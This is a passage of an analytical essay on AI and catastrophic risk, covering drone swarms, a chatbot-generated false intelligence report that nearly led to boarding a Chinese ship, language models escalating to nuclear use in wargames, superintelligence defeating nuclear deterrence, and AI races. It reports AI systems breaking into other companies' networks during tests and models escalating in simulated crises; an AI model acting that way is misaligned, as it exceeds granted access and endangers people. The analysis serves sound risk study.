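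All six are scenarios, and Maas and colleagues do not estimate how likely any of them is. The evidence for some has grown since they wrote. In 2023 they knew of no state that systematically used AI-enabled weapons for cyberattacks. The journalist Biddle (2026) recounts in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that by September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI systems had unexpectedly broken into other companies' networks during internal tests. These incidents make an AI attack on NC3 less hypothetical, though they involved company networks rather than nuclear command systems.

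### Why drone swarms are a smaller danger

Campaigners against military AI often warn about swarms of small drones that find and kill people without human control. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, depicted such attacks in its *Slaughterbots* videos of 2017 and 2021. Maas and colleagues concluded that a swarm was unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near future. They defined a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths across several regions of the world within a few years.

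A state that already has nuclear weapons would gain little from using a drone swarm for mass killing, partly because of cost. The physicist Anthony Aguirre estimated that a killer drone might cost as little as $100. If half the drones failed and delivery doubled the price, an attack that hit 100,000 people would need 200,000 drones and cost $40 million. At the same rates, killing a million people would take two million drones and $400 million. An American Minuteman III missile with three nuclear warheads costs about $48.5 million, and a single warhead can kill hundreds of thousands of people. A state without nuclear weapons might still find drones easier to get, because they do not require uranium or plutonium.

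Production is another obstacle. In 2019 the defence information group Janes expected the world to buy only about 2,000 attack drones and 80,000 surveillance drones over the following decade. Maas and colleagues conceded that the civilian drone industry, which sold around five million drones in 2020, could make a global catastrophe possible if it switched entirely to weapons. Insect-sized drones might be cheap enough to build in far larger numbers, but they could hardly carry enough power or explosive to do more than reconnaissance.

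The war in Ukraine has weakened the argument that attackers couldn't produce enough drones, since Ukraine alone now builds well over a million small attack drones a year. Delivery remains a problem, because someone would have to bring millions of drones within range of cities on several continents and release them before anyone could respond. Terrorists would find it hard to prepare such a large attack in secret.

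Maas and colleagues allow for exceptions. Drones could spread a biological weapon, and the death toll would then depend on the disease rather than the number of drones. A government could also use drones to commit genocide against its own people. But even the researcher Alexey Turchin, who takes catastrophic drone swarms more seriously than most, thought them unlikely to become an existential risk.

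### The false report about a Chinese ship

A 2026 case shows how an AI error can pass through several layers of a military organisation. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported it for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on four anonymous sources.

That spring, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific asked an AI chatbot about the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), which quotes CNN at length, the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst missed the error, used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it up the chain of command.

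Commanders believed the report and prepared to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said armed troops were getting ready to board, and two said military aircraft were in the air. Officials examined the report more closely only just before the operation. They found that AI had generated its contents and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, so they called off the boarding. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

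Much remains unconfirmed. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific declined to comment to CNN. US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the region, did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying and did not say where it was bound. The claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from one of the four sources. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says an analyst caught the error, but in the other accounts the analyst wrote the report and officials caught the error.

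If the sources are right, several safeguards failed in a row. The chatbot gave a false answer, the analyst trusted it, and the report's standard format gave commanders no obvious reason to treat it differently from others. Maas and colleagues had anticipated trouble from AI in the computers that supply intelligence, far from any nuclear weapon. The last check worked, but late, and apparently because someone chose to look more closely. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the US armed forces have no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target selection.

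The opportunities for such mistakes are increasing. In January 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to give all three million of his department's civilian and military staff access to leading AI models. Several officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards. Nobody has published how many AI-written reports are wrong or how many of the errors go uncaught, and one near miss is not enough to show how common such errors are.

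### From one boarding to extinction

Biddle, who writes for The Intercept, sees the ship case as the extinction risk that the technology industry ignores. He argues that researchers and executives warn that AI with bad intentions could kill everyone, but stay vague about how. Meanwhile, an ordinary chatbot under direct human supervision nearly caused a clash between two nuclear powers, which he says "could have genuinely led to the extinction of the species". The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily M. Bender made a similar case in The Guardian, arguing that policymakers worry too much about hypothetical superintelligence and too little about unreliable AI in high-stakes settings, according to Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026). The Slashdot headline misdates the incident, which happened in the spring.

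Biddle's complaint about missing details also applies to his own scenario. The boarding would end in extinction only if it went ahead, China answered with force, the clash became a war, the war turned nuclear, and the nuclear war killed everyone.

The *Yinhe* incident of 1993 offers some evidence about the early steps. The United States accused the *Yinhe*, a Chinese freighter, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed it for weeks, and inspectors in Saudi Arabia eventually found no such chemicals on board. China protested angrily, but neither side fired a shot. China had agreed to the inspection, so an armed boarding during a regional war would have been more dangerous. Still, governments have strong reasons to stop before the next step, and they usually have days to find out what happened.

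The weakest step in the argument is the last one, from nuclear war to human extinction. Even the worst nuclear winter that Robock's group modelled, with 4,400 weapons on urban targets, left roughly a billion survivors. According to AI Frontiers, the United States has 3,700 warheads and China has about 600. If both countries fired all of them at cities, the total would still be slightly lower than in that scenario. A war that drew in Russia could be larger, but there is still no clear way it would kill everyone.

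The danger of nuclear war itself is harder to dismiss, because small risks add up. Suppose, for illustration, that a mistaken boarding has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a deadly clash, that the clash has a 1 in 10 chance of becoming a war, and that the war has a 1 in 10 chance of turning nuclear. Each boarding would then carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of nuclear war, and ten boardings a year would carry about a 1 per cent annual chance, which no government should accept. Biddle has found a plausible contributor to global catastrophe but has not shown that it leads to extinction.

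### Language models in simulated crises

The chatbot in the ship case supplied a false fact. Researchers have also tested what language models do when they make the decisions themselves.

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published an early experiment of this kind, in which language models played the governments of eight invented countries over 14 simulated days. Each day the models could negotiate, arm, attack or do nothing. The team tested five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. They ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios, which began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated at times in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to start arms races. Nuclear strikes were rare. The version of GPT-4 without the extra training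 was the most violent, which suggests that training makes a large difference.

Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, used much newer models in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meaning one for limited use against military targets. All-out nuclear attacks on the enemy's homeland were rare. No model surrendered or gave way to its opponent's demands, though some reduced the level of violence.

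These results are easy to overstate. Nuclear weapons were used at least once in 95% of the games, but each game involved many decisions, so this does not mean that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time", as AI Frontiers puts it. The sample was also small, at 21 games. No real city was at risk, and the rules of a crisis game can encourage escalation by offering many ways to escalate and few to settle. The rules of the two experiments differ too much for a comparison to show whether newer models are more aggressive than older ones.

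The experiments are more useful as a warning about the advice models might give. A staff officer who asks a model for options might receive a list that leans towards force, and might not recognise the bias. To measure that danger, researchers would have to compare the decisions human teams make with and without a model's advice, because counting how often models fire when they play alone doesn't show how their advice affects people.

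### The case that humans will stay in charge

AI Frontiers objects that no government is likely to let AI make the decisions it made in Payne's games. An enemy might manipulate the AI's inputs, and there are no past nuclear wars to train it on. Leaders are also too confident in their own judgement to give up the most important decision they could face. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese armed forces found none for nuclear decisions.

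Public commitments support this view. France, the United Kingdom and the United States committed to human control in a joint paper submitted to a 2022 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. The US defence authorisation act for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop. According to Horowitz, China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States have all said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions.

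Russia, which has one of the two largest arsenals, is not on that list, nor are India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. In 2018 President Putin announced an uncrewed underwater vehicle that would carry a nuclear weapon, now called Poseidon, although there is some dispute about how close it is to deployment. The existing pledges are also mostly statements of policy. No inspectors check them, and a later government could abandon them.

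A larger gap is that the pledges mainly concern who gives the order. The 2022 American nuclear policy goes further than most commitments by requiring a human in the loop for actions "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on nuclear use. But in the ship case a human was in the loop at every stage, and the analyst who was supposed to catch the chatbot's error missed it. AI Frontiers agrees that AI is making nuclear war more likely by feeding people's misjudgements and shortening their time to think, and argues that research and arms control should concentrate on those dangers.

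This also helps explain why Biddle calls the danger neglected while AI Frontiers complains about millions of dollars in research grants. The grants have funded much research on whether AI would choose nuclear war. Biddle is worried about analysts who use chatbots and commanders who do not know where a report came from. To address those problems, the armed forces need routine measures such as labeling AI-generated text and checking the original evidence a second time.

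### Whether any of this needs superintelligence

Errors by AI short of superintelligence can cause escalation. Oko used no machine learning when it raised its false alarm in 1983, and the chatbot in the ship case failed at a task a careful analyst could have done by hand. Such systems are dangerous because they are unreliable, so making them more capable could reduce some of the risk.

Horowitz argues that the risk from AI depends on the gap between how well a technology works and how well people think it works. Early on, enthusiasm can exceed performance, and users stop looking for errors. Later, people may trust a system less than it deserves. A model that is right 999 times in 1,000 is better than one that is right nine times in ten, but its users may be less prepared when it is wrong. Horowitz offers this account as a theory, and says it is too early for evidence to show whether AI will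 make nuclear war more or less likely.

His main prediction is that states that fear losing their nuclear weapons in a first strike have more reason to automate their warning systems, delegate launch authority in advance or fire before the enemy's missiles land. States that are confident in their second-strike capability, meaning their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, have time to check a warning. The prediction fits decisions about nuclear forces better than it fits the ship case, where nobody was trying to automate anything nuclear. But it suggests that superintelligence could make this mechanism much more dangerous. If superintelligence could find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or if governments merely believed that it could, they would have less reason to wait for a human to check the alarm.

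## Whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent and bring lasting domination

A state that could find every hidden submarine and missile launcher might be able to destroy its rivals' nuclear weapons in a surprise attack and then make demands that nobody could refuse. Some writers on AI expect superintelligence to give its first owner this power, and think the owner could keep it forever.

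### The argument for a decisive strategic advantage

Nick Bostrom made the general case in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). If AI improves fast enough, he argued, the leading project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. It could then form what he calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, added the military details in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Together, their argument has four premises:

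1. Faster research: once AI does AI research, progress speeds up so much that a lead of a year or two, or even a few months, leaves one state with superintelligence and its rivals without it.
2. New weapons: that state puts the equivalent of billions of scientists to work on military technology and makes a century of progress in less than a decade. Robot factories turn the designs into weapons.
3. Disarming of rivals: the new weapons can destroy or block every rival's nuclear forces at little cost to the attacker.
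4. Rule without challengers: since nobody can retaliate, the state shuts down all other AI programmes and stops any rival from ever catching up.

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call this the dominance doctrine in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. They point out that it assumes the owner can keep control of its superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. The Gulf War is reasonable evidence that better technology can win a conventional war quickly. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons,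 so the war provides no evidence about disarming a nuclear power.

North Korea is a better test, and the political scientist James Fearon discusses it in an essay for the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). It has a tiny economy and 7 per cent as many people as the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. Fearon compares great-power conflict before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win the auction if it cares more about what is at stake.

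The premise that rivals can be disarmed is therefore the hardest to establish, and the rest of the argument depends on it. Goldstein and Salib (2025) conclude in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that the winner of an AGI race will not rule the world unless AGI defeats nuclear deterrence. Otherwise, the winner could beat its rivals in proxy wars but could not safely invade them.

### How many warheads would still deter

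In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the policy researchers Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy describe three ways to take away a rival's ability to retaliate. An attacker can destroy the weapons, disable the systems that carry the launch order, or shoot down the missiles after launch.

An attacker could combine these methods, so none of them has to be perfect. Suppose a surprise attack destroys 95 per cent of China's roughly 600 warheads, leaving 30. If missile defences then stop 90 per cent of those, three reach their targets.

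Strategists disagree about whether so few weapons would deter an attack. Winter-Levy says most academics think a first strike makes no sense unless the attacker is very confident of destroying the whole arsenal, since even 10 per cent of Russia's or China's would devastate the United States. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. He considers how much loss to risk a political question that technology cannot settle. A leader who would never risk three cities over a trade dispute might risk them to escape permanent subjection.

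### Finding the submarines

Submarines are the hardest target. An attacker has to destroy all of them at nearly the same time, because a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines, and modern ones are so quiet that they occasionally collide with each other underwater.

AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite images of wakes. But Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains that software cannot fully make up for a quieter submarine or a noisier sea. A more sensitive detector catches more submarines but also raises more false alarms. Defenders can also make detection harder with jamming and decoys.

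Geography also helps the defender. American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Russian and Chinese submarines stay closer to home, where aircraft, mines and seabed sensors threaten anyone hunting them. New sensors are easier to install and maintain there than across a distant ocean, so Stefanick expects the sensors to protect submarines more than endanger them. He thinks all three fleets will remain reliable for at least 20 years.

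More recent work supports him. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI analysis of passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, improves detection, and only gradually. Warming seas may even make submarines harder to find. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) simulated conditions in the North Atlantic and Western Pacific and found that underwater detection range is shrinking in most areas.

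Others expect the opposite. The ANU National Security College's *Transparent Oceans?* (2020) warned that countering new detection methods might become impossible. An article from City St George's, University of London, suggests that by the 2030s the oceans could become as transparent to sensors as the skies became to radar. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes how satellite radar could look for wakes, satellite lasers could search the top 200 metres of water in clear weather, and underwater drones could follow whatever the satellites found.

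Much of the disagreement is about the pace of research. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that AI speeds up undersea sensing research tenfold from 2030. By 2040, the science would be fifty years beyond the level expected when America's new Columbia-class submarines retire. This is a thought experiment, not a forecast, but it shows why a promise of 20 safe years is less reassuring if 20 years of research might take two. Someone would still have to build the sensors and deploy them across the oceans.

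### A calculation for a submarine fleet

Suppose a country has $N$ submarines at sea, and an attacker finds and destroys each one with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is

$$P = 1 - p^N$$

The United States has 14 nuclear-armed missile submarines, according to the Hoover Institution. If all were at sea and the attacker had a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance that at least one would survive would be 77 per cent. To reduce that to 1 per cent, the attacker would need a 99.93 per cent chance of destroying each submarine. Some are always in port, where satellites can see them, but even with only eight at sea, the attacker would need a 99.87 per cent chance against each.

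The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. A new kind of sensor, a stolen patrol plan or a flaw in the fleet's communications might expose every submarine together. Let $q$ be the chance of such a discovery, and assume that the attacker then destroys the whole fleet. Otherwise, the first formula applies:

$$P = (1-q)(1-p^N)$$

For 14 submarines, the chance that at least one survives is:

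| Chance of destroying each submarine ($p$) | No shared discovery ($q = 0$) | 50 per cent chance of one ($q = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.99% | 50% |
| 90% | 77% | 39% |
| 99% | 13% | 7% |
| 99.9% | 1.4% | 0.7% |

When $q$ is 50 per cent, the chance of survival cannot rise above 50 per cent however many submarines the country builds, because a larger fleet protects against the chance loss of individual submarines but not against a weakness they all share. Soviet submarines had such a weakness from the 1960s to the 1980s. They were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, so the US Navy became good at tracking them, though never good enough for a disarming strike.

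An attacker would also have to know $p$ and $q$. It could secretly follow a rival's submarines for months to test its sensors, but it could not rehearse destroying them all at once.

### Finding launchers and hitting silos

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on trucks, which hide under netting and bridges or in tunnels, and often move at night or under cloud. AI looks better suited to finding these trucks than to searching the ocean. Satellites and other sensors probably already collect more data than human analysts can examine, and radar works through cloud and darkness. The AI would not need to locate each truck exactly, because in most unclassified models the attacker bombards the whole area where a truck might be. Narrowing that area reduces the number of warheads needed per truck.

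The defender has cheap ways to respond that don't require advanced AI. It can cover roads with netting, build dummy launchers, drive the real ones faster or, in a crisis, shoot down satellites. In the Gulf War, coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks, but a survey commissioned by the US Air Force found no indisputable proof that they had destroyed even one. The case shows that simple hiding can work well, but sensors have improved greatly since then, so it may not always work.

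AI could also improve deception. An analysis from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, describes underwater drones that imitate missile submarines and fake images inserted into satellite feeds. Edward Geist of RAND argues that combining all the sensor data needed for a disarming strike may be beyond any computer. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far.

The positions of missile silos are known, so the difficulty is hitting them before they fire. Pimpale notes that a submarine-launched missile on a low path could travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. He also expects accuracy to improve enough for attackers to use much smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths from a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands. That would weaken one of the moral barriers to such an attack.

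### Stopping the missiles

Missile defence would have to detect a launch, track perhaps hundreds of missiles at 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys and destroy them, all in less than 30 minutes. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an analysis posted on an online forum, estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in space to reliably destroy a single North Korean missile shortly after launch. The United States would have to spread them around the planet because it could not know where a launch would come from.

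Pimpale replies that AI could make interceptors cheap. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the side building missiles can always afford to overwhelm the defence. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and the rival's missiles still cost $1 million each, the defender would have the advantage.

That is a hundredfold cut, and just breaking even would take a tenfold one. At the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examines, research and administration make up roughly 50 to 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall only two- or threefold. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper components and manufacturing. Pimpale thinks this is possible, since a satellite part that sells for over $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware. If he is right,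 the danger requires AI that is very good at engineering but not necessarily superintelligent.

Even a perfect missile shield would not stop every nuclear weapon. Fearon suggests that a threatened state could send underwater drones into the attacker's ports or smuggle small bombs into its cities, perhaps along drug-smuggling routes. Goldstein and Salib add that the state could threaten to cause a nuclear winter by setting off a hidden stockpile on its own territory. This last threat is weaker than it sounds, because a nuclear winter would come from the smoke of burning cities, and a remote stockpile would not set any on fire.

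### Blocking the order to retaliate

An attacker might stop anyone from ordering the use of nuclear weapons, rather than attack the weapons themselves. In the United States, it would face well over a hundred separate command and communications systems, including satellites, radars and aircraft. Some countries' command bunkers are 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit.

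Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to help an attacker, and the hardest to assess. The attacker would need access to some of the best-protected networks in the world, and discovery could start a war. It could not test its software on the real target, so it would have to rely on a model of a secret system. Fearon thinks stricter separation from outside networks and codes printed on paper could protect the most important links.

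A successful cyberattack would probably only delay retaliation. The missiles would still exist, and the attacker would have to destroy them before launch orders got through. Some countries have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. A British submarine commander who concludes that an attack has destroyed Britain opens a letter from the prime minister, which may contain an order to retaliate. North Korea announced in 2022 that its nuclear forces would strike automatically if an attack endangered their command system. Such arrangements make a disarming strike harder to carry out, but they also increase the risk of accidental war.

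### Fearon's objection and a reply

Fearon thinks many warnings about superintelligence are like Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* where the players make up the rules as they go. If someone imagines an AI that hacks a nuclear command system, the defender can disconnect the system. That person can then imagine an AI that brainwashes the officers who run it. Fearon has no answer to an AI that could do this, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the world's five biggest problems.

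He traces the difficulty to the definition of superintelligence, which requires people to reason about abilities that, by assumption, they cannot currently conceive of. He calls "vastly exceeds human capabilities" "more of a placeholder than a definition", and suggests asking what such a machine could not do.

He answers first that no machine can break the laws of physics. An AI would also have no basis for predicting a plan of attack that a general chose by tossing a coin in private. Wars depend on so many hidden facts and interactions that even a perfect reasoner would lack the information to forecast them. A brilliant weapon design is useless until people have built the factories, trained the crews and made thousands of smaller decisions.

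Fearon draws a stronger conclusion about nuclear war. He thinks a deliberate first strike is unlikely, because a disarming strike involves thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can test together, and he does not see how an AI could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success. He accepts that fear of a first strike could make a crisis more dangerous, and that a one-sided lead in cyberwarfare could greatly strengthen conventional forces, at least for a time.

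Random choices can hide where a submarine will go next, but they do not help if a sensor can detect where it is now. The impossibility of a full test is a more serious obstacle, because greater intelligence does not remove it. But it restrains only leaders who want proof, and a president might trust an AI without a test if it had been right about nearly everything for years.

Fearon's complaint about definitions is fair, since nobody can refute a threat that nobody can describe. However, a threat that is hard to conceive is not necessarily improbable. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and twelve years later atomic bombs destroyed two cities. Pruet and colleagues point out that quantum algorithms for breaking codes, the gene-editing tool CRISPR and capable generative AI all came as surprises. People can also expect a result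 without knowing how it will come about, just as a beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can be confident of losing without being able to predict the moves.

This reply shows that an unforeseen breakthrough is possible, but not how likely it is. It is a reason to set $q$ above zero in the submarine formula, but does not help in choosing between 1 per cent and 50 per cent. The chess comparison also has limits, because a government, unlike a chess player, can hide its weapons and add new ones during the contest.

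### Whether rivals would have time to respond

Most of the defender's options take time, so Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into military advantage with how fast rivals adapt. If rivals adapt too slowly, there may be a period when a disarming strike could work. Rivals would probably notice thousands of new interceptors or an ocean full of sensors, but they might miss a sudden, large improvement in the software that interprets data the attacker already collects.

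*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that even a large American lead would probably not be enough against China, which has its own AI industry and could use the time its arsenal gives it to build a stronger one. Russia has far more warheads but almost no ability to compete in AI, and smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to disarm or pressure. The paper suggests that the country leading in AI might not need to disarm such countries, because it could outgrow them economically and demand a series of concessions, each too small to justify nuclear war. North Korea is evidence against this, since it has remained far poorer than its rivals for decades without giving up what its rulers value most.

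The leader could also lose its advantage through theft. Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to win, warned in 2024 that American AI companies had such poor security that China could easily steal their key algorithms. It might also steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. With a stolen copy of an automated AI researcher, China could start its own intelligence explosion.

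The country that invents a technology first may not be the one that uses it best. The Modern War Institute's analysis cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that technologies such as electricity took years or decades to spread, and that a country's ability to adopt them widely often mattered more than where they were invented.

Slow production may be the most important limit. On Ord's figures, a state six months behind could lack the equivalent of five years of research, but the leader would still need time to turn that research into weapons. The Trump administration estimates that Golden Dome, its planned missile defence system, will take three years to build. If the leader began a project of that length on the day it achieved superintelligence, a rival six months behind would have its own superintelligence for the last two and a half years of construction. Robot factories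 could shorten the work, but the leader would have to build those first. Rivals might also threaten to sabotage the project before it was finished.

### When domination would be an existential catastrophe

If one state did overcome all these obstacles, the war itself might kill relatively few people. Pimpale estimates tens of thousands of deaths, fewer than in many civil wars. The war could still be an existential catastrophe if it led to a bad enough lock-in. A regime that kept people poor and afraid for as long as humanity lasted, or never let them correct its mistakes, would destroy most of what later generations could have achieved.

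Foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany. Other tyrannies ended when soldiers refused to fire on crowds, officers staged coups, or a dictator died and the successor changed course. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could remove nearly all such threats to a dictator. A state that had conquered the world would have no foreign enemies, robot soldiers and police would never disobey, and AI surveillance with near-perfect lie detection could find dissenters before they organised. An AI system might even keep enforcing a ruler's wishes after the ruler's death.

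World domination would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's term "singleton" is neutral and could include a democratic world government. Aschenbrenner hopes that the United States and its allies would use their lead to enforce safety rules while allowing many ways of life to continue. But any later leader with worse aims could use the same tools. Fearon observes that if AI really gave its owner godlike powers, no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with them.

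A state with such power also might not use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders believed the public would not tolerate it. That monopoly ended after four years, whereas a lock-in would have to last indefinitely, through changes of leadership and disputes within the ruling group, with AI systems that stayed obedient throughout. Superintelligence would plausibly remove many of the reasons past regimes fell, but no regime has shown that it could remove them all.

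## How fear of a rival's superintelligence could cause a race or a preventive war

Fear of superintelligence could cause a war even if superintelligence never gave anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because governments act on what they believe about a rival. In 2003 an American-led coalition invaded Iraq, mainly on the grounds that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors later found no stockpiles.

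In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) think it is far from clear that such an advantage is possible. They still worry that other governments will fear "trampling", their word for a country using AI to threaten another country's survival. Trampling would be an existential threat only in the security sense, since humanity could survive it. But a government that expected trampling might risk nuclear war to prevent it, or rush to build its own superintelligence with too little care.

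A state can fear a rival's AI even if the rival's government has no AI programme. After DeepMind built AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human, Chinese military researchers repeatedly treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

Suppose state A expects to have superintelligence in two years and state B does not. War would hurt both, so both should prefer a deal in which A goes ahead and promises to leave B alone. But B would have to give up its chance to stop A now in return for a promise it could not enforce once A had superintelligence. Scholars of international relations call this a commitment problem. The political scientist Robert Powell showed in 2006 that it can lead to war even when each side knows the other's strength and aims.

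Patell and Guest point out that superintelligence makes the problem worse in two ways. It could bring so much power that no penalty agreed beforehand would still matter. A's intentions could also change if a new president took office or the current one became more ambitious once domination was within reach. So even if B believes that A's leaders are sincere today, it could still distrust them.

A simple calculation shows when B would attack. Let 1 be the best outcome for B and 0 be subjection. B has a chance $p$ of winning a war now, the war costs it $c$ on the same scale, and it expects an outcome worth $q$ if it waits. Attacking pays when

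$$p - c > q$$

Suppose $p = 0.5$, $c = 0.3$ and $q = 0.05$. An attack is worth 0.2 to B and waiting only 0.05, so B attacks, although it is as likely to lose as to win. A settlement worth 0.25 to B would be better than war, and A could easily provide it, but B has no reason to believe that A would honour it.

If A can retaliate with nuclear weapons, $c$ rises to 0.6, an attack is worth −0.1, and B waits. B would wait even if it expected nothing from A, because on these numbers subjection is better than nuclear war. B's decision changes when the expected cost is 0.45, halfway between the two cases, so B would still attack if it thought the chance of nuclear retaliation was below 50 per cent. Limited or secret attacks are therefore more tempting than open war.

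The value of $q$ depends on B's beliefs. If today's balance of power is worth 0.5 to B, then $q = 0.05$ means that B is 90 per cent sure that A will subjugate it. With $c = 0.3$, B would attack only if it was more than 60 per cent sure. To be that sure, B has to believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that A will get it, and that A will use it against B. If B thinks each step is 80 per cent likely given the ones before, it puts the chance of all three at 51 per cent, which is too low for it to attack.

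### How likely a preventive attack is

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines whether states might go to war over AGI, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival. The newsletter Import AI summarized the answer as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". Advisers who brief a leader on how powerful superintelligence might become could help the leader prepare for it, but they could also give the leader a reason to attack.

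Researchers disagree widely about how likely war is. Patell and Guest place RAND's work at the low end. Karl Mueller of RAND, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explains that AI would have to give leaders a motive for war, and deterrence would then have to fail. Hostility between states has been common in the past 80 years, but war has been rare, and leaders usually avoid risks they know to be large.

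Deterrence can fail when leaders are desperate. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 because its leaders thought their position would only get worse, and Mueller can imagine Chinese leaders thinking the same if they were about to lose the AGI race decisively. He still considers major wars the easiest to deter, because the harm they would bring is obvious. Cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations take fewer resources and are easier to deny, so threats of retaliation do less to prevent them, and a small attack can grow into a war.

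### Why racing teams cut back on safety

A state that fears a rival's superintelligence can also try to build its own first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models how such a race affects safety.

In their model, $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus $s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

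Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. At $e = 0$ a team does not care who wins, and at $e = 1$ losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose enmity is at its maximum, every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by 0.3. If the leader took full precautions, the second team could overtake it by cutting back on its own. The leader therefore cuts its safety to 0.3, so the second team could overtake it only by dropping all precautions and making a disaster certain. The leader still wins, but with a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

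If no team knows any capability, even its own, nobody can respond to a particular gap. All teams then choose the same level of safety, $s = \mu/(en)$, or 1 if that is lower. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster when $\mu = 2$:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, $e = 1$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |
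| Two teams, $e = 0.5$ | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, $e = 1$ | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity makes the race safer, and in these examples more teams make it more dangerous. Surprisingly, not knowing the teams' capabilities never makes the race more dangerous than knowing them. Armstrong and colleagues qualify this slightly, noting that when enmity is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

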